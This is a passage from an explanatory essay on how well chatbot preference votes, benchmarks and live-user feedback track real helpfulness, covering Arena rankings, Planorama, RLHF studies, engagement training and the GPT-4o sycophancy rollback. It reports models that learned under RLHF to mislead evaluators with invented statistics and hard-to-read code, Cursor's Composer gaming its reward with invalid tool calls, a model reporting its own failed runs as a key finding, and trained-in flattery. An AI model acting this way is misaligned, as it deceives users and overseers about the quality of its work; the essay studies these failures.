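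Singh and colleagues demonstrated the effect by submitting the same 8B Cohere model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four models ranked between them, and that 17-point gap must be noise. Two different versions of a 32B model scored 1059 and 1097, a 38-point gap that is about 2.2 standard errors and probably includes a real difference. The paper's simulation is less helpful because the paper reports the benefit as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another.

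In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena disputed several of the paper's claims. It said it would state explicitly that every developer may test several variants. If a developer had tested more than ten at once, LMArena would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. It also argued that the selection bias disappears quickly as new votes come in, and pointed out that it publishes a score only for the model the developer releases. Willison found this reply disappointing because it didn't address developers' freedom to pick the highest scorer and keep the other scores private.

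Arena is right that new votes reduce the part of the excess that comes from luck. If it pools old and new votes, a rating that is 20 points too high by luck after 2,000 votes will be about 10 points too high after another 2,000. But if the developer has found a variant that suits Arena's voters better than it suits other users, more votes won't lower its rating. Style control can remove some of that advantage, as it did for Meta's special version of Llama.

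Hidden testing also affects benchmarks without voters, but variants of one model tend to fail on the same questions, so choosing the best-scoring variant benefits less from luck. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated that testing 27 related variants was equivalent to 5 to 19 independent attempts in their scenarios. They also checked 394 pairs of adjacent models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by tests with answer keys. In 391 pairs, the evidence was too weak to show that the higher-ranked model was better, even assuming no hidden testing.

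### Training on Arena's prompts

Singh and colleagues also tested whether access to Arena's data helps a developer. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had received less than a third combined. Unequal access matters because prompts repeat. In their sample, 7.3% of the December 2024 prompts appeared again word for word in January 2025.

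Researchers trained three copies of a 7B Cohere model with SFT, changing only the share of training data that came from Arena. GPT-4o then compared the copies' answers on Arena-Hard with those of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

| Share of Arena data | Arena-Hard win rate | MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Singh and colleagues see this as evidence of overfitting to Arena. Alternatively, training on real requests may make a model better at answering them, which a multiple-choice test wouldn't detect. Votes on another platform could help distinguish between these explanations, but the experiment used only an LLM judge.

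Either way, the result makes agreement between Arena-Hard and Arena weaker evidence about users in general. Arena-Hard takes its prompts from Arena, so training data that suits those prompts can raise a model's score on both. The rankings would then agree even if people with different requests saw no improvement.

Retiring models can also distort the site's rankings. Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models without listing them as retired. The Bradley–Terry model can compare models that were never paired, as long as they have opponents in common, but it assumes that the kind of request stays the same. Singh and colleagues simulated four models while the prompts shifted from one type of task to another. Retiring one model halfway through changed the final order of the others, because its old results no longer reflected the current prompts.

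### Reweighting benchmark questions

Instead of collecting more votes, researchers can try to make existing benchmarks better at predicting them. Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, propose a method called BenchAlign. An ordinary benchmark counts every question equally, but success on some questions may say much more about which models people will like. BenchAlign gives each question its own weight, so that model $i$'s score is

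$$s_i = \sum_m w_m x_{im}$$

where $x_{im}$ is the model's result on question $m$ and $w_m$ is the question's weight. To find the weights, BenchAlign needs a set of models whose order of preference is already known. It minimises

$$\sum_{i \succ j} \log\big(1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}\big)$$

where the sum covers every pair in which model $i$ is preferred to model $j$. This is the loss that developers use to train a Bradley–Terry reward model, but with whole models in place of answers. Once it has the weights, BenchAlign can rank a new model from its results on the questions, without any new votes.

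Gutierrez and colleagues used results from more than 4,000 models on about 21,000 knowledge, maths and reasoning questions. They found the weights using small and medium-sized models, then tested them on models with at least 70 billion parameters. The table shows how many pairs of large models each method ranked correctly.

| Target preference | Equal weights | Best single task | BenchAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
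| Helpfulness (ArmoRM) | 54% | 68% | 78% |
| Helpfulness (GPT2 reward model) | 48% | 62% | 62% |
| Honesty (ArmoRM) | 56% | 69% | 77% |
| Honesty (DPA reward model) | 57% | 68% | 75% |

Equal weights did little better than guessing, and BenchAlign did clearly better in three of the four cases. But the preferences came from reward models rather than people. The reward models scored each model's answers to instruction-following prompts. One of them, ArmoRM, is strongly biased towards bold text, so BenchAlign may have learned to predict formatting preferences as well as helpfulness.

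It would be hard to collect real votes on enough models. BenchAlign needed about 1,000 models with known preferences, and Arena's text leaderboard had only 427 in November 2026. Gutierrez and colleagues found that 20 models could be enough, but they identified those 20 with hindsight. The method would also struggle with two copies of one model, because they will give the same result on most questions.

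### Adding a few votes to many verdicts

Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that combines a small number of human labels with a large number of automatic ones. It suits comparisons of training methods because it works on just two models. An LLM judge compares their answers to many prompts, and people vote on a random sample of the same kind of pairs. The estimated win rate is

$$\hat{w} = H + \lambda\,(J_{\text{all}} - J_{\text{voted}})$$

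Here $H$ is the new method's win rate in people's votes, and $J_{\text{voted}}$ and $J_{\text{all}}$ are its win rates with the judge on the pairs people voted on and on the large set, respectively. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the judge's verdicts count.

Suppose the judge prefers the new method on 58% of 10,000 pairs. On another 500 pairs, the judge prefers it 57% of the time and people prefer it 52%. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimate is 53%, which is the judge's 58% minus the five points by which it overrated the method on the 500 pairs. The estimate is right on average even if the judge is biased towards length, bold text or its own style, because the votes measure the total effect of those biases on this pair of models.

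That doesn't guarantee a more precise estimate. If the judge agrees with people on 70% of pairs, the standard error in this example is 2.5 points, compared with 2.2 points for the 500 votes alone. For two evenly matched models, $\lambda = 1$ helps only if the judge agrees with people more than 75% of the time. Below that, the disagreements add more noise than the extra verdicts remove. A smaller $\lambda$ fixes this, and the best value here, about 0.4, gives an estimate of 52.4% with a standard error of 2.1 points.

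With an unlimited supply of verdicts and the best choice of $\lambda$, the share of votes that a judge can save is

$$\rho^2 = (2a - 1)^2$$

for evenly matched models, where $a$ is how often the judge agrees with people and $\rho$ is the correlation between their choices. A judge with 85% agreement cuts the votes needed by about half. With 70% agreement, which is more typical for close models, the saving is only 16%. Detecting a 55% preference would then take about 670 votes instead of 800, and detecting a 51% preference would still take nearly 17,000.

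## Do people prefer the answers that help them?

When people vote for the answer they like, they usually haven't tried to use it yet. To find out whether the preferred answer is also more helpful, researchers have to collect people's choices and then see what happens when people act on the same answers. Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) did both in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*.

Planorama is a website where 126 people answered 300 multi-step questions, half maths and half trivia, guided by plans from language models. For each question, a model such as GPT-4o or Claude 3 Opus wrote two plans that differed in detail, number of steps and strategy. Neither plan gave away the answer, so a plan could help only by leading the person to it.

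Participants first saw both plans and picked the one they expected to help them answer more accurately and quickly, or declared a tie. The site then gave them one of the two plans at random, one step at a time, regardless of their choice. They had a calculator for maths, a web search for trivia and three minutes to finish. Balepur and colleagues recorded whether the first answer was right and how long the correct answers took. They collected 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts.

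The study checks whether the answer people mark as better is the one that helps them. This tests the labels used in preference training, but doesn't compare training methods or finished models.

### Separating the plan from the person

Nobody could try both plans for a question, because they would know the answer the second time. Different people therefore used the two plans, and one plan might get the stronger users by luck. Examiners have the same problem when candidates sit different papers, and they solve it with item response theory, which estimates every person's skill and every item's difficulty together. In Planorama, an item is a question combined with one of its plans. The chance that person $j$ gets item $i$ right is

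$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma\big(\gamma_i\,(\theta_j - \beta_i)\big)$$

where $\theta_j$ is the person's skill, $\beta_i$ is the item's difficulty, and $\gamma_i$ is how sharply the item separates strong users from weak ones. A second equation does the same for the time that correct answers took. The two equations share an underlying difficulty, so a single number covers both accuracy and speed. Two items with the same question can differ in difficulty only because of their plans, and the plan with the lower difficulty counts as the more helpful one.

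Suppose plan A has a difficulty of −0.5, plan B has 0.5, and $\gamma$ is 1 for both. A strong user with a skill of 1 succeeds 82% of the time with A and 62% with B. A weak user with a skill of −1 succeeds 38% of the time with A and 18% with B. If all the strong users happened to get B and all the weak users got A, the raw success rates would be 62% for B and 38% for A, and B would look much better even though it is the worse plan. Item response theory can correct for this because the same people also answered other questions. Balepur and colleagues reached the same conclusions with simple averages, so the results don't depend on this model.

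### Close to a coin toss

Most people preferred the more helpful plan in 52.0% of maths pairs and 55.7% of trivia pairs, counting ties as half. Across all 300 pairs, the majority favoured the more helpful plan in 152 and the less helpful one in 129, and the other 19 were ties. With 150 pairs of each kind, the 95% intervals extend about eight points either way, so neither percentage is clearly different from chance.

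Models did little better. GPT-4o judged which plan would help people more, six reward models scored the plans, and an agent built on GPT-4o tried to follow them.

| Source of the choice | Picked the plan that helped people (maths) | Same (trivia) | Agreed with people's preference (maths) | Same (trivia) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's preference | 52.0% | 55.7% | – | – |
| GPT-4o as judge | 58.7% | 56.3% | 67.3% | 68.7% |
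| Six reward models | 51.3–60.0% | 50.7–53.3% | 53.3–66.7% | 59.7–66.3% |
| GPT-4o agent's own success | 57.3% | 62.7% | 55.3% | 49.0% |

GPT-4o was better at predicting what people would like than what would help them. Balepur and colleagues say the same of reward models, but their results fully support this only for trivia. In maths, only two of the six reward models predicted people's preferences better than they predicted what would help. All six did worse than chance at picking the plan that helped the agent, so using them to train a planner for agents might make the planner worse.

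People may be better judges than these figures suggest, because the labels for "more helpful" are uncertain, with only about seven attempts per plan. If people succeed 90% of the time with one plan and 80% with the other, then, ignoring speed, seven attempts at each will rank the plans correctly only about 69% of the time. Someone who always picked the better plan would then score about 69%, and someone who picked it 60% of the time would score about 54%, which is what people scored overall.

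Another of the study's tests avoids this problem because it doesn't require knowing which plan is better. Balepur and colleagues compared people's results when they were randomly given the plan they had picked with their results when they were given the other one. They were about as accurate and as fast with either plan. This also counts against the idea that each person picks the plan that suits them personally.

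The test can't rule out a small benefit. If the success rates of two plans differ by ten percentage points and people pick the better plan 60% of the time, getting the plan they chose instead of the other raises their success rate by two points on average. People may have some skill at choosing, but it helped them very little here.

A weak link like this would shrink the gains that method papers report. By the rough calculation at the start, LSC-DPO's advantage over DPO amounts to winning about 55% of votes. If the winner of a vote is the more helpful answer 54% of the time, whichever method produced it, the new method is more helpful on

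$$0.55 \times 0.54 + 0.45 \times 0.46 = 0.504$$

or 50.4% of prompts. Detecting an advantage that small would take more than 100,000 comparisons of outcomes. If people actually choose correctly 60% of the time, the figure is 51%. Ordinary chat differs from Planorama, so neither number is an estimate for LSC-DPO.

### What people went by

Balepur and colleagues used regressions to predict, from simple features of the plans, how much people preferred them and how much the plans helped. For both maths and trivia questions, people preferred plans with fewer steps and fewer words per step. In trivia they also preferred plans that repeated words from the question. In maths they preferred plans that kept reusing the same words, perhaps because these looked more structured. The features explained 12% of the variation in preferences for maths plans and 14% for trivia plans, but none of the variation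 in how much the plans helped in maths and only 5% in trivia.

People were partly right to prefer shorter plans, since these did help in trivia. Repeating the question didn't help in either subject. GPT-4o and the reward models relied on these features much more than people did. The features explained 37% of the variation in the models' preferences for maths plans and 58% for trivia plans. In trivia, the models preferred plans with more steps, although plans with fewer steps helped people more.

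In earlier comparisons of ordinary answers, people usually chose the longer one. A reader judging answers to someone else's question loses little by choosing the more thorough one, but Planorama's users had to carry out every step themselves.

Balepur and colleagues also read all 129 pairs in which most people preferred the less helpful plan. In one, a basketball player scores 345 points in 15 games, making four free throws and five two-pointers in each, and the question is how many three-pointers she averages per game. One plan is to work with season totals and divide at the end. The other is to divide 345 by 15 first to get 23 points a game, subtract the 14 points from free throws and two-pointers, and divide the remaining nine by three. Most people preferred the first plan, perhaps because it follows the common advice to add up before dividing. Everyone who used the second plan got the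 answer right, compared with 30% of those who used the first.

Some flaws in a plan appear only when someone follows it. One trivia question asked which country invented the sport that the Auckland Aces play. People preferred a plan to look this up in a single search, but one person who tried it ended up on an irrelevant page. The other plan used two smaller searches, and everyone who followed it succeeded.

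In 100 failed attempts with the least helpful plans, the steps were usually correct, but the person or agent carried them out badly. Checking the plans for errors therefore wouldn't have solved the problem. A more helpful plan may be one that is easier to follow, and that is hard to judge by reading the plan.

### When training rewards approval

Even if approval is a fair guide to quality at first, it may become a worse one once a model is trained to win it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using seven-billion-parameter models that are now old and small. (This is not the Wen who studied the accuracy of reward models.) The study compared each model before and after RLHF, so it measures the effect of that training step and doesn't rank RLHF against other methods.

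In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it. Each task used 250 questions with known answers, and evaluators earned more when they were right.

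For reading, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and the other on people's judgements of answers to the same kind of question. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem, because the students mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts | Wrong answers that people approved |
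|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements on the same task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers became hardly any more correct. In all three cases, a developer who tracked approval would have seen a clear improvement, while users would have received about as many wrong answers as before and found them harder to recognise. In the second row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

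The students' verdicts were right for 69% of programs before training and 54% afterwards. So their approval was a reasonably good guide to correctness at first, but training removed most of that connection.

The models became more persuasive in several ways. On a question about funding for open-access journals, the trained model backed a wrong answer with invented economic statistics, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. Programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the students had to rely on their own tests. One program from the trained model passed every test that its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but often failed the first test an evaluator tried.

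The passages in the reading task averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read, so the time limit forced evaluators to rely on the model's argument. People who check answers carefully would probably do better, but the condition isn't unrealistic, because people often ask a model about a document to avoid reading it. The programming reward was also unusually crude. It was based on two easy tests, so the model would naturally learn to pass tests like those.

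As a control, Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct. This training made the models more correct, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. The harm therefore came from what the reward measured rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

### Programmers at work

Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The RealHumanEval*, measured preference and success with people doing longer tasks. They gave 243 programmers, most of them students, 35 minutes to complete as many coding tasks as they could. Some had no assistant. Others had one that suggested code as they typed (autocomplete) or one that answered questions in a chat window. Each assistant used a single model, and these are the results for the three models that the study tested in both forms:

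| Model | Time per task, compared with no assistant | Suggestions accepted | Chat replies with copied code | Helpfulness rating out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 10 seconds slower | 9% | 29% | 4.2 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 64 seconds faster | 5% | 27% | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 78 seconds faster | 15% | 35% | 5.1 |

Programmers without an assistant took 400 seconds per task on average, and CodeLlama 34B seems to have saved people time. Yet they accepted less of its code than of the 7B model's and rated it lower. Mozannar and colleagues conclude that preferences don't correlate with performance, but that conclusion rests largely on one model. GPT-3.5 came first on every measure in the table, and the difference in acceptance between the two CodeLlama models could be noise (p = 0.19).

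Programmers often accept a suggestion just to see it properly and then delete it, so acceptance is a hasty judgement. Mozannar and colleagues also tracked whether accepted code was still there up to a minute later. By that measure, both GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama 34B beat CodeLlama 7B, which matches the time savings. The code people kept was a better guide to their productivity than the code they first accepted.

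Gains in benchmark scores only partly carried over to productivity. The benchmark was HumanEval, a set of short programming problems with solutions that software checks, so this comparison does not test the link between preference and success. The chat version of CodeLlama 34B scored 19% higher than the 7B version, and people using it finished tasks 22.8% faster. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama 34B, but people using it were only 8.3% faster, with a 95% interval from 11.2% slower to 24.6% faster. GPT-4o brought no significant further gain in speed. None of the assistants significantly raised the number of tasks people completed.

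The kind of task may explain some of this. HumanEval consists of algorithmic problems, and the assistants appeared to slow people down by 11.4% on problems of that kind. They appeared to cut the time people spent reorganising data by 26.3% and editing existing code by 17.1%.

### Current models on real work

The models in these studies are one or more generations old. More recent evidence comes from Epoch AI, a research group that grades models on tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research. Graders check each output against the requirements an employee's work would have to meet, and the score is the share of requirements it meets.

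Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, describe a score of 65% as a failed task, because a person still has to find and fix what is wrong. In one task, GPT-6 Astra planned and ran an experiment on other models but set their token budget too low, so 22% of runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. Someone comparing two write-ups could easily have missed the mistake and voted for the one with the more interesting result.

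In that October round, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 65%. They were also close on Epoch's index of benchmark results, at 166 and 164 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that the two newer models roughly tied on the index, but Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher on the graded work, at about 82% to 65%. None of the six models in the test met the employee standard on any task. The models also ranked their own output above better work by people.

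This comparison shows that two models can score about the same on a broad set of benchmarks and still differ a lot in the quality of their work. However, it compares finished models rather than training methods, and Epoch's index isn't a preference benchmark.

The ranking of models may depend on whose work they are tested on. The October round had only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). If the gap between two models has a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, the average gap over 11 tasks has a standard error of 7.5 points. A 17-point lead would then be fairly good evidence that one model is better at tasks like these, but not that it is better at office work in general. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance. Chat votes produced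 another ranking, with Fable 5.2 eighth on Arena's text leaderboard in November.

### What else people want

Unlike maths and trivia questions, many requests to a chatbot have no single right answer. Someone who asks for a wedding toast wants the right tone, and someone who asks for an explanation wants it to be clear and easy to read. Their preferences could be sound even if they don't predict success on a quiz.

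Mozannar and colleagues' results give this reply some support. Programmers rated chat as significantly more helpful than autocomplete, although they worked about equally well with both. Several complained that the chat version of CodeLlama 34B was slow. It took about ten seconds to respond, while the others took about five. The delay had no significant effect on their performance, but waiting is unpleasant, so it is reasonable to rate a slower model lower. Balepur and colleagues also accept that preferences matter. They compare training for help alone to making people eat their vegetables, and suggest taking people's preferences into account as well.

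But the reply doesn't explain the central result of Planorama. Participants there were predicting which plan would help them answer accurately and quickly, not choosing the one they would enjoy more, and they did little better than chance. Wen and colleagues' evaluators likewise had to judge correctness, and earned more for getting it right. People in both studies wanted what the researchers measured but had trouble recognising it.

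The reply is more convincing as a limit on how far these results extend. The success of a wedding toast depends mostly on whether people like it. With medical or financial advice, people want a good result but often can't judge the advice beforehand, so preferences there may be as weak a guide as they were in Planorama. A pleasant tone can also become flattery, which people may prefer even when it doesn't help them.

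Asking people after they have used an answer might help, but it isn't enough on its own. Programmers gave CodeLlama 34B a low rating after working with it for 35 minutes, but each had used only one assistant, so they couldn't know that they would have been slower with the 7B model.

A study with random assignment can measure a difference that no single user can see. Balepur and colleagues' user study cost about $4,000. A study with the same number of attempts, split evenly between answers from two training methods, would have a good chance of detecting a three-percentage-point difference in success rates if 85% of attempts succeed.

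## What happens when live users' reactions become the measure?

Planorama's participants worked on questions that researchers had picked. Users of a deployed chatbot ask their own questions, and the company running it can see what millions of them do next. The company can also run an A/B test, the most direct way to find out whether a training gain reaches users, but it is hard to decide which behaviour to count as success.

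### What users leave behind

Users rarely tell a chatbot's developer what they think of an answer. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that people put a heart on about 0.1% of messages from Meta AI, Meta's general chatbot. Other signals are more common but harder to interpret.

| Signal | Who supplies it | How often | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
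| Thumbs or emoji | Users who bother to click | Rarely | Most users, and errors nobody noticed |
| Rephrased request or new attempt | Users who are still trying | When an answer disappoints, or out of curiosity | Users who gave up |
| Another message, or none | Everyone | After every answer | Whether people left satisfied or fed up |
| Wording of the next message | Users who reply | Most turns of a long chat | Silent users, and users who believed a wrong answer |
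| Choice between two answers | Users who see both | When the company asks | How well the chosen answer worked |
| Return visit | Everyone | Days or weeks later | Which answer, if any, brought them back |

An abandoned chat is especially ambiguous, because the user may have found the answer or given up on getting one. Hearts add to the ambiguity, since Han and colleagues found that people often use them to close a conversation, and that messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes another Meta project, the models behind user-made characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. One of the project's signals counts a reply as good if the user writes again within ten minutes, so a warm goodbye would score badly on it despite attracting hearts.

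Developers can also infer satisfaction from the text of a conversation. A classifier labels the user's next message as thanks, a complaint, a correction or a repeated question. Arena's agent leaderboard counts praise and complaints similarly. This method covers far more people than feedback buttons do, and users who complain often say what went wrong. But users may thank a model for bad advice if they don't know it is bad, as the cook who got four friendly steps for rinsing a chicken would.

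Nie and colleagues trained models to predict thumbs-up and continued conversation, and found four biases in them:

- Users tend to skip the thumb on a clarifying question and click on the final answer, so the model learns to prefer wordy answers to questions.
- Users often click at the end of a chat, where pleasantries are common, so the model learns to favour flattery.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the model can score a reply by recognising the use.
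- The model puts too much weight on the user's mood earlier in the chat and too little on the latest reply.

Return visits avoid some of these problems but are a poor measure of any single answer. Han and colleagues found that new users whose share of first-day messages with hearts was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. If 20% of users normally came back, that would correspond to about 21.3% coming back. Ten points is a huge difference for a share that averages 0.1%, and people who like chatbots may be more likely both to click hearts and to return.

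*Reinforcement Learning from Statistical Feedback* (2023) argues that whether one person returns depends on too many other things to serve as a reward, and uses the results of A/B tests between groups of users instead. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024) warns that retention may not match what developers care about, then replaces it with average time spent per user, which has the same weakness.

### Training a model to earn hearts

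Han and colleagues tested whether users' heart reactions could guide training. They trained a reward model on a million Meta AI messages, 100,000 of them with hearts, to predict whether a message would get one. They then had ten versions of the chatbot answer the same 10,000 prompts and compared each version's average predicted score with the change in hearts when it went live. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten versions, the 95% interval runs from about 0.8 to 0.99, but even the low end is a strong correlation between an offline score and live behaviour.

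However, none of the ten versions had been trained directly to earn hearts. Han and colleagues then tried this with three copies of a 70B Llama model that differed only in how much the heart score counted in training. All three were also trained with a helpfulness reward model, based on annotators' preferences, and a safety reward model. Each copy then answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

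| Weight on hearts | Hearts, compared with baseline | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The larger gain, 280 extra hearts per million messages, is well beyond what chance would produce, but the smaller one may not be. Han and colleagues report a p-value of 0.034 for the smaller gain, using a calculation that treats every prompt as independent. One user can send many prompts, so the real uncertainty is greater.

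The copy with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye for no reason. When one user typed gibberish, it replied with a farewell, then repeated it after each new message. If a "bye" doubles the chance of a heart, the extra goodbyes would raise total hearts by only about 2%, but the total rose by 28%. The rest of the gain probably came from tone, since the answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

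Response length hardly changed, so controlling the win rate for length would have made little difference. Both heart-trained copies asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

The helpfulness scores came from a reward model, so their fall shows that training for live users' reactions can conflict with training for annotators' preferences, but not that users got less help. Safety scores also fell. Han and colleagues preferred the middle setting, and recommend using the heart score to screen new models only alongside checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

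### Two training algorithms on live users

Nie and colleagues aimed at engagement rather than reactions. They ran week-long A/B tests, typically with a tenth of traffic on each version, and measured

$$\text{breadth} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D} Y_{i,d} \qquad\qquad \text{depth} = \frac{\sum_i S_i}{\sum_i A_i}$$

where $Y_{i,d}$ is 1 if user $i$ engaged in period $d$ and 0 otherwise, $D$ is the set of periods in the test, $S_i$ is the user's total engagement, and $A_i$ is 1 if that total is above zero. If the periods are days, breadth is the average share of days on which people used the product. Depth is how much they used it, counting only people who used it at all.

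Depth can rise because a model drives people away. Suppose 50 people send ten messages each and 50 send two, for an average of six. If a new model puts off 25 of the light users entirely, the average among the rest is 7.3. Depth has risen by 22% while total use has fallen, so depth needs to be measured alongside breadth.

These are some of the published results:

| Change | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|
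| GRPO instead of online DPO | +1.52% | not given |
| Training prompts from the latest model's chats instead of older ones | +1.6% | +10.6% |
| Adding images on request | +1.7% | not given |
| Version 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| Version 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% |

The top row is the kind of evidence that method papers lack. Both models started from the same checkpoint and used the same training data, differing only in the training loss. Online DPO learns from pairs of newly written answers, while GRPO uses the scores of all the answers to a prompt. Nie and colleagues think this gives GRPO more to learn from. GRPO's advantage is small. Someone who used the product on 2 days out of 7 would now use it on 2.03. Choosing fresher prompts and adding pictures each increased breadth by about as much.

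Nie and colleagues give no interval for that result and don't mention repeating the training, so GRPO's lead might not appear in a second run. They also give no win rate for the two models, so we can't tell whether a preference benchmark would have predicted the lead.

A reward model trained on user traffic preferred version 12's answers to the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the 50 to 65% typical of successful versions. But with live users, engagement breadth stayed flat and depth fell. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, had preferred version 12 only 43.7% of the time. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited errors in the user-traffic model, and they now treat any win rate above 65% as a warning. The case shows that the highest-scoring version in a series can be the worst one to release, though the 65% threshold rests largely on this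 one failure.

Seven of the eight versions released after launch increased engagement, and some of the increase probably reflects real improvement. Between versions 2 and 8, the share of test replies in which characters broke their instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%, and people who set up a character presumably want it to stay in character. By version 15, unnecessary refusals in users' chats had fallen from over 20% to under 5%. But Nie and colleagues didn't ask users whether they were satisfied, and a week is too short to learn whether users were later glad of the time they spent.

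An earlier experiment on Chai, another platform for chatting with characters, also suggests that the choice of signal matters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) compared reward models over 30 days. One that predicted whether the conversation would continue lengthened conversations much more than another that predicted whether the user would ask for a different reply. Long conversations may be the aim on such a platform, but people with a practical question, such as one about tax, would rather have short ones.

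### When the work has to last

Coding tools offer signals closer to helpfulness, because the companies that make them can see whether users keep the code. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, retrains its Composer model on users' responses and can release a new checkpoint every five hours. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report an A/B test in which the model's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

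The new version was also 10.3% faster, which may partly explain why users complained less. How much of the code users keep is better evidence, as it was in Mozannar and colleagues' study of programmers, but it doesn't prove that the code works.

Composer also learned to exploit gaps in the reward. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, so the model began making invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail and avoided a penalty. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. This reward produced too many clarifying questions, whereas Meta's reward models had learned from thumbs ratings to undervalue them. Neither result shows how many clarifying questions users want.

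For Tab, its autocomplete tool, Cursor used a reward that makes staying silent an option. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model should speak up only when $p$ is above 25%. According to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying the two gives about 1% more accepted suggestions. People therefore got nearly the same amount of code they wanted with fewer interruptions, a real benefit that the higher acceptance rate alone would misdescribe.

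### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. When one user asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, the model replied that it had potential. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about a day.

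OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave more detail on 2 May. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, along with changes to memory and the use of fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

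OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no tests of the separate changes, so we don't know how much of the harm came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked.

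Before launch, offline tests, including tests of behaviour, generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in the A/B test seemed to like it. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred this version's answers and were more likely to come back daily. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model based on the offline and A/B results, and later called that the wrong decision.

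The gain had transferred to live users, yet OpenAI withdrew the update as harmful. More votes or a larger A/B test wouldn't have helped, because nothing suggests the test mismeasured what people liked.

But many users complained loudly as soon as everyone had the update. Perhaps people who enjoyed the flattery at first grew tired of it, or perhaps most still liked it and a minority hated it. An average from an A/B test can't show which happened, and it can also hide severe harm to a few people.

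OpenAI then changed how it releases models. It said it would:

- treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good
- add tests for sycophancy to the release process
- give more weight to hands-on testing
- consider an opt-in trial phase before release
- announce even subtle updates and their known limitations.

### Would a longer test have caught it?

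In its first account, OpenAI also promised to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight. That would help with flattery that people soon tire of. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that users returned more often, which suggests that a common long-term measure also favored the sycophantic version. OpenAI restored a version that had been in use since late March, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the last couple of updates as too sycophantic.

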